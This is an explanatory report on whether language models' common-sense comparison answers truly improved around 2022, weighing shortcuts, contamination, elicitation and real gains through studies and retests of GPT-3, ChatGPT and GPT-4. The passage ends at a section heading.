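# Was the 2022 improvement in language models' common-sense answers real?

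## What changed in 2022, and how could it be explained?

Language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and people use them to answer questions. Until about 2022 they often failed at common sense, which is the everyday knowledge that nearly all adults share and seldom write down, and the simple inferences people draw from it. They failed even on comparison questions, which ask which of two things has more of some property. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, from July 2020, the software engineer Kevin Lacker asked OpenAI's GPT-3 whether a toaster or a pencil is heavier, and it answered that the pencil is.

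Three years later, *NEWTON* (2023), a study of what language models know about physical objects, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it is true that a grater is sharper than clothing. GPT-4 picked "true", and so did GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from the family behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Comparing this question with the earlier one shows little, because they concern different properties and use different formats, and a random guess would get either one right half the time. But by the end of 2022 ChatGPT was answering most questions of this kind correctly, and researchers disagreed about why.

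### How a language model produces an answer

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and starts again. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, note that the probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. For an answer made of the tokens t₁, t₂ and t₃:

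P(answer | input) = P(t₁ | input) × P(t₂ | input, t₁) × P(t₃ | input, t₁, t₂)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in the training text. Nobody enters a list of household objects and how much they weigh, and the model has no such list to consult, whether its answer is right or wrong. *PatchLens* (2026) includes quiz questions about chatbots for lay readers. In one, the correct explanation of a true answer from a chatbot without search tools is that the model generated it from patterns in its training and it happened to match a fact. Another covers a chatbot's explanation of its own answer, which is also newly generated text, not a record of the steps that produced the answer. Asking GPT-3 why it chose the pencil would therefore not have shown how it reached that answer.

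A model's answer also depends on how the program picks each token. At a setting called temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, while at higher temperatures it sometimes takes less probable ones. Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, reported most of their 157 tests from August 2020 at both temperature 0 and temperature 0.7. In an invented example, GPT-3 gives "pencil" a probability of 55% and "toaster" 45%. At temperature 0 it would name the pencil every time. At temperature 1, where the program draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it would name the toaster in nearly half of the runs. A reader can't tell from one recorded answer whether GPT-3 was nearly tied between two words or strongly favored the wrong one.

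A prompt is the text a user gives the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question or instruction, while a few-shot prompt also includes a handful of worked examples, whose pattern the model continues without any change to its parameters. *NeuroComparatives* (2023), a study of how well models generate comparisons, uses a few-shot prompt that begins with an instruction and five examples, including that pineapples are heavier than blueberries and that sofas are larger than chairs. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence, "Compared to computer keyboards, game controllers", which the model completes. Lacker's prompt also had five worked examples, but they were about life expectancy, presidents and baseball, so they showed GPT-3 the question-and-answer format but not how to compare objects.

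Two kinds of further training follow the first, long stage of text prediction. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses, so that it answers a request instead of continuing the text. Chang and Bergen point out that the model is still learning to predict the next token, but now from a curated set of texts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for the kind of responses human raters preferred. According to OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT (2022), trainers ranked several responses to the same message, and a second model learned to predict those rankings. Its predictions then served as the reward. OpenAI cautioned that this stage of training relied only on preferences and had no source of truth, which matters for factual questions.

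### The models in order

| Date | Model | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1.5 billion parameters; continues whatever text it receives |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion parameters; picks up a task from examples in the prompt |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions |
| Early 2022 | text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | A later instruction-tuned model in the GPT-3 line |
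| April 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion parameters |
| November 2022 | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Adds RLHF to the davinci line |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Dialogue training and RLHF, with free public access |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Successor to the GPT-3.5 series behind ChatGPT |

The model names are used less consistently than the table suggests. In *GPT-3の新しい言語モデルが発表されたので色々と質問してみた* (2022), a Japanese blogger who tried text-davinci-003 in the month it came out described it as an improved InstructGPT and dated its announcement to 29 November. OpenAI wrote that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, using the same methods as for InstructGPT. But Chang and Bergen class text-davinci-001, which *NeuroComparatives* used as its InstructGPT model, and text-davinci-002 as instruction-tuned without any reinforcement learning. In a paper from 2022 or 2023, "GPT-3" can mean the original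 model or one of these descendants. Anyone comparing two published results has to check which model was used, because "GPT-3" and "ChatGPT" may differ by one training stage or several.

"The 2022 jump" refers both to a change in the models, which OpenAI and Google made in steps over the year, and to the public's first use of them. Few people had used the models themselves before November 2022. Lacker had to join a waiting list for a closed trial. Marcus and Davis, two of the best-known critics of GPT-3, could not get access at all in 2020, so a colleague who had it ran their tests for them. ChatGPT was free and open to anyone, and it had a million users within five days, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

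According to OpenAI, ChatGPT started from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022, so some of what astonished people in December had existed since the spring. A reader who knew GPT-3 only from its answers about the toaster and the pencil saw more than two years of changes at once. That would have felt like a jump even if the models had improved at a steady pace.

### Five explanations

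A model can reach a right answer in more than one way, as GPT-3's replies about weight show. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022) reports that GPT-3 correctly chose the metal when asked whether a handful of metal or a handful of feathers is heavier. But it also chose the metal when asked about a kilogram of each, and it answered that a kilogram of lead is heavier than a kilogram of metal. A single crude rule, "name the material that people call heavy", would produce all three replies, and it would get full marks on a test that asked only about handfuls.

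Such a rule is a shortcut, a way to predict the right answer from a surface clue without the knowledge or reasoning the test is meant to measure. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe an example in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. BERT, an earlier language model, came close to human performance on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers) in which the task was to choose which of two statements was consistent with an argument. Certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the correct choice. When researchers altered the items so that these words no longer helped, BERT fell to roughly the level of random guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that many subtler clues remain undiscovered, and that larger models can exploit them better.

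One possible explanation is contamination, which means that the training data contained the test questions, their answers, close paraphrases of them or many examples of the same task. Lacker guessed in 2020 that no web page compared toasters with pencils by weight. His published transcript then became such a page, and any later model whose developers collected new text from the web could have trained on it. The same is true of every failure that a critic posted online with the right answer.

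Other critics suspected that people were correcting the model's answers by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT 3* (2022), a March post on a Columbia University statistics blog, cited OpenAI's statement that about 40 contractors had labelled data for InstructGPT, and concluded that these contractors were cleaning up GPT-3's answers. If they were, the improvement would be a set of corrections to individual answers and would cover roughly the examples that critics had published.

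On the elicitation view, the testers were at fault. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has by changing the prompt, the answer format or the final stage of training. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spent much of 2020 experimenting with GPT-3, applied this idea to the toaster and pencil question. He suggested that if GPT-3 gets the comparison wrong, asking more questions with better settings may fix it. In his view, a failed prompt shows only that this prompt failed, and testers should ask whether any prompt works. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion, complained that people kept citing Lacker's post as proof of GPT-3's stupidity. The commenter argued that a model at temperature 0 can repeat a wrong answer forever, even when sampling several answers and ranking them would nearly always give the right one.

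Some evidence supports this view. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), researchers followed up on the questions about metal and feathers by giving GPT-3 an unfinished sentence, which said that "most people" think the kilogram of metal is heavier, "but in reality". GPT-3 answered that the two weigh the same. In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023), a GPT-3 model correctly answered 13 of 15 simple questions about a mop, a pencil and a whistle, including whether a pencil would still work without its graphite.

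Still, counting any successful prompt is a very lenient standard when a question has only two possible answers. A model that guesses randomly and independently on five prompts has a 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, chance of answering correctly at least once. The words "most people say" also hint that the obvious answer is a trap, as *Causal Parrots* itself notes. A fair test of elicitation would fix one prompt in advance and apply it to many questions.

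Scoring can hide knowledge, much as a bad prompt can. In *NEWTON*, a small model, Flan-T5-small, answered the grater question with "(b) True", although option (b) was "False". A scorer who goes by the letter would mark this reply wrong, even though "True" is the right answer.

That leaves the possibility that the models really had improved. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, took prompts that Marcus had used to expose GPT-2's failures and ran them on newer models, to argue that larger models would overcome such failures. Davis and Marcus objected, in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), that anyone who retests only the failures can find improvement but never deterioration. This objection is stronger than it may seem, because the models' answers vary from run to run. If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly 70% of the time,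 it will fail about 30 on the first run and get about 21 of those 30 right on a second run, even though the model hasn't changed. To show that a newer model is better, a retest also has to include the questions that the old model got right.

In this report, a real gain means that the newer models answer everyday questions more reliably when nobody has given them the answers. Experiments can address whether that happened, and the gain could be real even if the models understand nothing. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey in which 480 researchers in natural-language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, with 51% agreeing that it could. They also ask whether "shortcut" would still be the right word if a vast system of correlations did everything that human understanding does.

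| Explanation | How the better answers came about | What tests should then show |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | The tests contained surface clues, and newer models exploited them | Scores hold up when testers remove the question and leave only the answer options |
| Contamination | The training data contained the questions or close relatives of them | Scores fall on unseen or reworded questions |
| Human correction | Paid workers supplied answers to questions on which critics had caught the model out | Only the publicised questions improve |
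| Scoring or elicitation | The older model already had the knowledge, and the prompt or the scoring hid it | The older model does about as well as the newer one once testers change the prompt or the scoring |
| Real gain | Newer models became more reliable on everyday questions in general | New, reworded and balanced questions improve too |

A set of questions is balanced if no surface clue favours the right answer. For example, a tester might ask both whether a toaster is heavier than a pencil and whether a pencil is heavier than a toaster, so that a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

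Several of these explanations can be true at once. A benchmark may contain clues, a quarter of its questions may also appear in the training data, and the models may still have improved on the rest. Some results fit more than one row of the table. If a score drops when testers reword the questions, the model may have memorised the old wording, or the rewording may have removed a clue. Testers need to run the benchmark without the questions to find out which. Good results on new questions could come from a real gain or from better elicitation, and testers can't tell which unless they also give the older model a good prompt.

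Instruction tuning is the hardest explanation to place in a single row. Human workers write many of its examples, so it could be seen as correction by hand. But a few thousand examples might equally only bring out what the model had already learned from billions of words of ordinary text. Whether that second case counts as an improvement depends on whether the question is about the model's knowledge or the answers users get.

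## Why did researchers doubt that a model trained on text could say which thing is heavier?

People rarely write down what everyone already knows. A novelist who mentions a toaster and a pencil has no reason to add that the toaster is heavier. Researchers call this reporting bias, meaning that what people write is a skewed sample of what is true. In *Verb Physics*, Forbes and Choi (2017) give "My house is bigger than me" as an example of a true sentence that hardly anyone says. They connect this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational rule about how much information a speaker should give.

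Researchers argued that a model trained only on text would never learn everyday comparisons, such as which of two things is heavier. Writers leave these comparisons out because readers don't need them. Training the model on ten times as much text wouldn't help, they argued, because the extra text would leave out the same comparisons.

Reporting bias also distorts the facts that people do write down. *Are Elephants Bigger than Butterflies?* (Bagherinezhad, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier programs that searched the web for the size of a car and got a figure that was too small, because the searches found toy cars more often than ordinary ones. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) had a language model complete a sentence about what cats usually drink, and its top choice was coffee. They attributed this to how often people drink coffee in the literature the model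 had trained on.

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that text doesn't contain a fact if nobody states it. Forbes and Choi point out that "Tyler entered his house" implies that the house is bigger than Tyler, although the sentence doesn't mention size. If enough sentences imply facts like this, a program might be able to learn them. Researchers didn't yet know whether programs could do this in practice, and they spent the next few years testing it.

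### Questions without a written answer

Some researchers tested machines with questions whose answers nobody had written down, so that a program couldn't look them up. The computer scientist Hector Levesque (2014), in *On our best behaviour*, asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Hardly anyone has discussed this, but an adult can work out that a crocodile couldn't, because it has short legs and the fences are too high for it to jump.

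Levesque worried that programs could reach right answers through simple tricks. One trick is to answer no whenever a search finds no evidence for yes. This gives the right answer when the question is whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase, but it would also rule out a gazelle, which could probably jump the fences.

Comparison questions can work in the same way and can be much easier. In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made the news for persuading 33% of the judges at a competition that it was human. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger. It replied that it couldn't make a choice right now, and asked where he was from. It then said that a camel and an ant each have "something between 2 and 4" legs. *No the Turing test has not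 been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard blog, explains that such replies fooled some judges because the program posed as a child who wasn't fluent in English, which gave them an excuse for its mistakes.

Eugene Goostman wasn't a language model, so its failure isn't evidence about what text contains. But in one of his questions to it, Aaronson suggested that a more convincing chatbot could search the whole web for plausible answers. Reporting bias is a reason to expect such a chatbot to do well on trivia and badly on the shoebox question.

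Levesque also proposed a more systematic test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* defines a schema as a pair of sentences that differ in only one or two words and contain an ambiguity that is resolved in opposite ways in the two sentences. In the original example, from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, the program has to say who "they" are in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The answer is the councilmen, but it changes to the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated".

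The pairing is meant to keep programs from scoring well with simple tricks. A program that always picks the first group in the sentence gets one version right and the other wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. To get both right, it needs some knowledge of why a council would refuse a permit. Many schemas depend on comparisons of physical things. In a well-known one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big in one version and too small in the other. To work out what "it" refers to, the reader has to know that an object must be smaller than the container it goes into.

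Commonsense Reasoning, a website that promoted the challenge, announced a contest in 2016 with a $25,000 prize, but no program won it. Scores stayed poor until about the end of 2018 and then began to rise, although researchers later found flaws in many tests of this type.

### How much does text reveal about size and weight?

To test size directly, Bagherinezhad and colleagues asked people which of two objects is bigger, with "not obvious" as a third option, and kept only the pairs on which people agreed. If people said A was bigger than B and B was bigger than C, the researchers also added the pair A and C. This gave 486 pairs from 41 objects, and a random guess had a 50% chance of being right on each pair.

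The researchers' text-only baseline, which followed earlier work, searched the web for phrases that give an object's height or width in units. It averaged the results for each object and named the one with the larger average, scoring 63.4%. The researchers then built their own version, which used the same kind of search phrases but assumed that the logarithms of an object's sizes follow a bell curve. It scored 75.3%.

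The mathematics shows where the 12 points came from. If the logarithm of each object's size has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P(A is bigger than B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The program answers "A" when this probability is above one half, which happens exactly when μ_A is larger than μ_B. So the new version compares geometric averages, while the baseline compares ordinary ones.

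In an invented example, a search finds two apples, each 8 cm tall, and an apple sculpture 800 cm tall. The ordinary average is 272 cm, so the baseline would rank an apple as taller than a 200 cm door. The geometric average is about 37 cm, which is still too high for an apple but correctly places it below the door.

This matters for the argument from reporting bias, because missing text was not the only reason the baseline failed. Text on the web already held enough information for a score of 75%, and the older method did not use all of it. Bagherinezhad and colleagues emphasise what photographs added. They estimated relative sizes from photographs that showed both objects, correcting for each object's distance from the camera. Photographs alone gave 78.4%, and photographs and text together gave 83.5%. They concluded that the two sources complement each other, and that text very rarely compares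 sizes directly. Still, the scores of their text-only and image-only versions differ by only about 15 of the 486 pairs.

Forbes and Choi tried to use the indirect hints, starting from verbs. If someone threw something, the thrower is probably bigger and heavier than the thing, and the thing moves faster. Their program linked each verb pattern to the pairs of objects that appear with it in a very large collection of text. If it learned that people are bigger than basketballs, it assigned a higher probability to throwers being bigger than what they throw, and it could then apply this to other things that people throw.

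The program had to predict whether the first object in a pair had more of a property than the second, less of it or about the same amount, so random guessing would score 33%. The five properties included size, weight and speed. Forbes and Choi gave the program the answers for 5% of the object pairs and 20% of the verb patterns. It scored 70% overall and 76% on weight.

A simpler program is a better comparison than random guessing. It used only word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text, and it scored 66% overall and 67% on weight. So the reasoning about verbs added 9 points on weight and 4 overall, but it lowered the score on speed by 2 points. When Forbes and Choi supplied only 5% of the verb patterns, the overall advantage disappeared.

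They concluded that it is possible to overcome reporting bias and extract unspoken knowledge from language. Their results support this but also show how unreliable verbs are as evidence. One crowd worker illustrated "stopped" with a person stopping a fly with a jar, where the jar is heavier than the fly. Others gave a person stopping a car with the brake, where the car is heavier than the brake. The answers were not always obvious to people either. On weight, all three workers who judged a pair agreed only 56% of the time.

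### The same questions for language models

Unlike these two programs, the five models that Talmor and colleagues tested were language models in the sense that they predict words. All five came from the BERT family. Such models learn by filling in hidden words in a passage, so a researcher can pose a comparison as a sentence with a gap, such as "The size of a nail is usually much ___ than the size of a pen." The model's answer is whichever of "larger" and "smaller" it gives the higher probability. This is a zero-shot test, meaning that the model gets no extra training for it.

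Four of the five models scored between 50% and 56%, when guessing would score 50%. The fifth, RoBERTa-Large, scored 84%. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT, but its developers trained it on ten times as much data and tuned the training more carefully. Neither more data nor a larger model was enough by itself, since the smaller RoBERTa model scored 50% and the large version of BERT scored 52%.

Talmor and colleagues tried several wordings and kept the one that worked best on average, but they warn that a model may still score low because the wording doesn't suit it. They therefore also gave the models some extra training on animals and tested them on other objects. RoBERTa-Large rose to 91%, but a baseline that had never learned to predict words reached 74% after the same training, so the zero-shot score is the better guide to what RoBERTa-Large had learned from ordinary text.

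Even that score doesn't show how often the model contradicted itself. The paper prints RoBERTa-Large's answers for every pairing of eight objects, from a nail to the sun, with each pair in both orders. In 9 of the 28 pairs, the model chose the same word both times. It put a nail as smaller than a pen and a pen as smaller than a nail, and it put a house and an airplane each as larger than the other. The model answered 84% of the questions correctly but got both orders right for only 68% of the pairs. Guessing independently each time would get both orders right for 25% of the pairs, so RoBERTa-Large had clearly learned something about size but couldn't apply it consistently.

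Its comparisons of ages were more fragile. Given two ages, it correctly filled in "younger" or "older" 98% of the time. When Talmor and colleagues gave birth years instead, it scored 76%, which is still respectable because the larger number now belongs to the younger person and the model has to reverse its answer. When they kept the birth-year sentence but used numbers that looked like ages, such as being born in the year 24, accuracy fell to 12%. The model seemed to ignore the sentence and treat the numbers as ages. Talmor and colleagues concluded that these models don't succeed at reasoning tasks through abstraction as people understand it.

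Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, examined what information the models contained, regardless of the answers they gave. They gave BERT a short sentence stating that an object is heavy and took the list of numbers that BERT computed for it. Then, without changing BERT, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict the object's weight from those numbers, as one of 12 ranges that correspond roughly to orders of magnitude. If such a simple classifier can predict the weight, the numbers must already contain that information in an accessible form.

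The classifier picked the right range for 33% of objects with BERT and 36% with ELMo, another language model of the period. A baseline that ignored the object scored 15%. A perfect score wasn't possible, because the same word can cover things of very different weights, as "crane" does for a bird and a machine. Zhang and colleagues put a loose upper limit at 54%. They judged that the models held a significant amount of information about scale but were "far from satisfying common sense scale understanding".

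Zhang and colleagues took the correct weights from a collection of measurements that a team including three of them had gathered automatically from the web. People may never compare a toaster with a pencil in writing, but a page that sells toasters may well give the weight in kilograms. The researchers thought that models learned scale in this way, by carrying magnitudes over from numbers to nearby nouns. To test the idea, they trained a version of BERT on text in which every number appeared in scientific notation, which makes the order of magnitude easier to see. On the comparisons from *Verb Physics*, it scored 76%, against 71% for ordinary BERT. That was almost as good as looking up the answers directly in the web measurements, which gave 77%.

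The scores in these four studies aren't directly comparable, because guessing earns a higher score on some tests than on others. The last column of the table shows each program's gain over the baseline as a fraction of the largest gain it could have made.

| Study | Task | Baseline | Best score from text | Highest possible | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagherinezhad and colleagues | Which of two objects is bigger | 50% | 75% | 100% | 51% |
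| Forbes and Choi | More, less or about the same, for five properties | 33% | 70% | 100% | 55% |
| Talmor and colleagues | "Larger" or "smaller" in a gap | 50% | 84% | 100% | 68% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Weight range of an object | 15% | 36% | 54% | 54% |

On all four tests, programs that learned from text scored between half and about two thirds of the way from chance to the top score. Even before GPT-3 appeared, these results were evidence against the strong version of the argument from reporting bias, which holds that text lacks these facts. A weaker version remained plausible, that text carries only a weak signal of these facts and programs recover them unreliably.

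RoBERTa-Large was the best evidence for optimists. It was still trained to fill in missing words, without photographs or a list of sizes, but with more text and enough parameters, accuracy rose from chance to 84%. Talmor and colleagues acknowledged that, with suitable data and training, word prediction can teach models skills "that might be surprising intuitively". If this continued, larger models would learn more of what people leave unsaid. But only one of the five models had succeeded, which was weak support for that forecast, and every model had failed on half of the eight reasoning tasks in *oLMpics*.

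### Lacker's test of GPT-3

GPT-3 had about 1,600 times as many parameters as the BERT model that Zhang and colleagues used. Lacker's informal test of GPT-3 in July 2020 became one of the best-known examples of its failures, but the model answered many of his questions well. It told him that a giraffe has two eyes and a frog has four legs, and that a dog might be in a bad mood because it was hungry or hot. Lacker wrote that ten years earlier he would have thought such a conversation was with a human.

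Lacker then looked for questions so mundane that nobody would have discussed them online, and chose to ask about weight. GPT-3 correctly answered that an elephant is heavier than a mouse, a toaster than a mouse, a can of soda than a paper clip, and a car than a football player. It was wrong only when asked whether a toaster or a pencil is heavier. Lacker thought that a person would get close to 100% on such questions, and called the result a step towards stumping the model.

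Four out of five sounds like evidence of knowledge with a gap in it, but five questions can't support much of a conclusion. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would do at least as well nearly a fifth of the time:

P(4 or 5 right) = (5 + 1) / 2⁵ = 6/32 ≈ 19%

The result is equally weak as evidence against GPT-3. A model that answers such questions correctly 95% of the time would still make at least one mistake in five questions about 23% of the time. The coin-tosser would get exactly four right 16% of the time and the reliable model 20% of the time, so Lacker's result hardly favours one over the other. Sixteen right out of twenty is the same proportion, but a coin-tosser would do at least that well only about 0.6% of the time.

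The order of the objects could also explain GPT-3's answers. Lacker asked about a mouse or an elephant, a mouse or a toaster, a toaster or a pencil, a paper clip or a can of soda, and a football player or a car. GPT-3 named the second object every time, which was right for every question except the one about the toaster and the pencil. A program that always repeated the second object would have given the same five answers, including the famous mistake. This doesn't prove that GPT-3 followed such a rule, but Lacker could have checked by asking each question again with the objects swapped.

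Lacker's guess that no web page compares toasters with pencils was an appeal to reporting bias. He supposed that some page must mention how many eyes a giraffe has, but that people learn about weights like these only indirectly. However, a page comparing a mouse with a toaster is about as unlikely, and GPT-3 answered that question correctly. If its answer reflected knowledge of weight, some of that knowledge must have come from indirect evidence. But GPT-3 may have just been choosing the second object, in which case its mistake about the pencil isn't evidence of what was missing from the web.

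Lacker had more success with nonsense questions. GPT-3 correctly answered that a spider has eight eyes, but it also gave his foot two eyes, and the sun and a blade of grass one each. It answered that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When he asked whether it understood these questions, it said that it did. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 could hold a normal conversation but couldn't reply that a question made no sense or that it didn't know the answer.

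These answers are better evidence of a real weakness than the pencil answer, since they form a consistent pattern and guessing between two objects can't explain them. But the prompt may have contributed. All five of Lacker's worked examples were sensible questions with confident answers, so GPT-3 was given no example of refusing to answer. Lacker noted this and linked to prompts that other people had already used to get GPT-3 to handle nonsense.

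### Reliability and understanding

By the summer of 2020, the better-informed doubts were partly about whether language models could answer comparison questions reliably, and no longer about whether they could ever answer one. RoBERTa-Large could compare a nail with a pen correctly in one order and wrongly in the other. GPT-3 correctly answered that a box held two pencils after Lacker put in one and then another, but when he added a pencil to a box of two shoes and took one shoe out, it left the pencil out of its answer. Nobody could depend on answers like these, even if most of them were right. Marcus and Davis made the same complaint when they published their tests of GPT-3 that August.

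Other doubts were about whether models had any understanding, and more right answers wouldn't necessarily remove them. Levesque's objection to "cheap tricks" applies equally to a program with a perfect score. On this view, the important result in *oLMpics* was the drop from 98% to 12% on ages, because someone who understands "born in" wouldn't make that mistake.

A model could also answer wrongly because people seldom mention the fact it needs, rather than because it lacks understanding. Talmor and colleagues also asked their models whether animals never, sometimes or always have a given feature, and the models couldn't reliably tell that a rhinoceros never has fur. The researchers suspected this kind of omission, known as reporting bias, and mention a study in which blind people showed a similar bias about the appearance of animals. Blind people understand what fur is, but they have to rely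 on what others tell them about a rhinoceros, and others seldom mention that it has none.

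## How much better were the answers after ChatGPT than before?

In 2022 and 2023, several people each tested an older and a newer model on the same everyday questions. Their results range from almost no improvement to a very large one. They compared different pairs of models, and they asked and scored the questions in different ways.

### The critics' own list

In August 2020, Marcus and Davis ran 157 tests on GPT-3, using about 80 distinct prompts. Most of the prompts were the opening of a short story for GPT-3 to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes (45%), 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, which were nearly right or barely possible.

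*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* reports a June 2022 test of 80 prompts from the list on text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered to the public. There were 40 successes (50%), 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen by about 5 percentage points in almost two years.

A gap that small could easily be chance. If both models had the same success rate p, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be

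SE = √( p(1 − p) × (1/157 + 1/80) )

With p = 111/237, the success rate for both years combined, the standard error is about 6.9 points. The observed gap of 4.8 points is 0.7 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about half the time. The results are also consistent with anything from a 9-point decline to an 18-point gain.

The formula treats the tests as independent, which they only roughly are, since the 2020 total counts most prompts twice and both years used the same prompts. But the temperature setting is a bigger problem. In 2020 Marcus and Davis ran most prompts once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7, while in 2022 they used only 0.7. The first 22 prompts on the two lists, which are mostly about food, drink and household objects, show how much this matters:

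| Model and setting | Successes on the first 22 prompts |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 in 2020, temperature 0 | 14 of 22 |
| GPT-3 in 2020, temperature 0.7 | 2 of 21 (one prompt ran only at temperature 0) |
| text-davinci-002 in 2022, temperature 0.7 | 8 of 22 |

On these 22 prompts, the newer model did much better than the older one when both ran at temperature 0.7, but much worse than the older one did at temperature 0. The comparison at 0.7 is fairer, although the 2020 runs also used two other settings that may have affected the answers. These prompts can't represent the whole list, but they show that the overall rise from 45% to 50% reflects changes in both the model and the settings.

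The scoring is also debatable. One prompt describes a diner who has no spoon and tries to drink soup using eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share his spoon, and Marcus and Davis called this a failure because no one in a restaurant does that. But the prompt arguably invites a continuation as odd as itself. In another story GPT-3 mentioned the look on a brother's face, which they marked wrong because the brother had no reason to look concerned, though the next sentence of the story could have supplied one. They were strict in 2022 too, when text-davinci-002 sensibly suggested asking the waiter for a spoon but lost the point by adding that a fork or a straw might do instead. More lenient scoring would probably raise both totals, and it could widen or close the gap between them.

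The 45% figure also doesn't measure how often GPT-3 responded sensibly to everyday situations. Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard, tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out those that the game continued sensibly. They kept no record of how many they threw out. They called their totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged researchers from measuring progress with the list. If anything, this selection should favour text-davinci-002 over GPT-3, because a close relative of GPT-3 had already failed on the prompts that were kept.

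Davis and Marcus noticed that the mistakes became less bizarre. In 2020, GPT-3 continued a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette by having someone start the Cremation Association of North America. The 2022 model mostly stuck to the subject and made subtler errors. The totals don't show this change because they count a subtle error and an absurd one equally. Some answers also got worse. If two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven are on the log. GPT-3 got this right in 2020, but text-davinci-002 answered five.

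Absurd answers hadn't disappeared by then. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) asked GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again. The answer was that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the earliest date was nine months away. Davis describes the paper's examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", so they don't show how often such answers occurred.

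### Six failures, then fifteen

Marcus and Davis published six of GPT-3's failures from 2020 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In June 2022 Scott Alexander gave the same six prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 and reported in Astral Codex Ten that it got four right, one half right and one wrong. For example, the older model had suggested sawing a door in half to get a wide dining table through the doorway, and the newer one suggested taking the legs off the table. The wrong answer was about a present for Jack, who already has a top. GPT-3 should have said that he would make the buyer take a second one back, but it wrote that he "will like a bottom".

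Davis and Marcus objected to his retesting only failures, and in early 2023 they added, in Communications of the ACM, that six prompts are too few. The arithmetic supports them. A model that succeeds half the time, as text-davinci-002 did on the full list, would get at least four of six right about a third of the time:

P(4, 5 or 6 right) = (15 + 6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 22/64 ≈ 34%

Rerunning a prompt can also change the verdict. Alexander got a correct continuation of the grape juice story, while Davis and Marcus got one they marked as flawed because it warned that the drink wouldn't taste great.

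Neither side's result refutes the other's. Alexander mainly claimed that newer models would stop failing on the particular examples critics had published, and within two years they had done so on four of the six. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, granted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he objected that the same general kinds of failure remained, which six prompts can't confirm or rule out.

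*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, is the closest thing to a later rerun. Its writer gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts that Alexander had quoted, nine that GPT-2 had failed and six that GPT-3 had failed, and judged every answer correct. Alexander had given the mid-2022 model 9 to 11½ out of 15 on the same prompts, depending on how strictly he scored. Even a model that is right 80% of the time would get all 15 right in only about 3.5% of attempts, so GPT-4 was very probably reliable on these prompts.

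However, the prompts had been public for about three years, along with Marcus and Davis's explanations of what was wrong with GPT-3's answers. Commenters on the post suspected that GPT-4 had trained on them. The writer replied that GPT-4 had answered a couple of reworded prompts just as well, which is some evidence against this, but a very small sample.

A rerun of the full list would have been more informative, since it includes the prompts that GPT-3 got right. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists later tests of GPT-4 and other models on mathematics, science and verse, but no repeat of the common-sense prompts between June 2022 and July 2025. In a January 2025 passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Common sense is still out of reach for chatbots*, Davis and Marcus acknowledged that more recent models no longer made the specific mistakes GPT-3 had made. They still thought that the models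 lacked a robust understanding of the world.

### Twelve thousand questions about size

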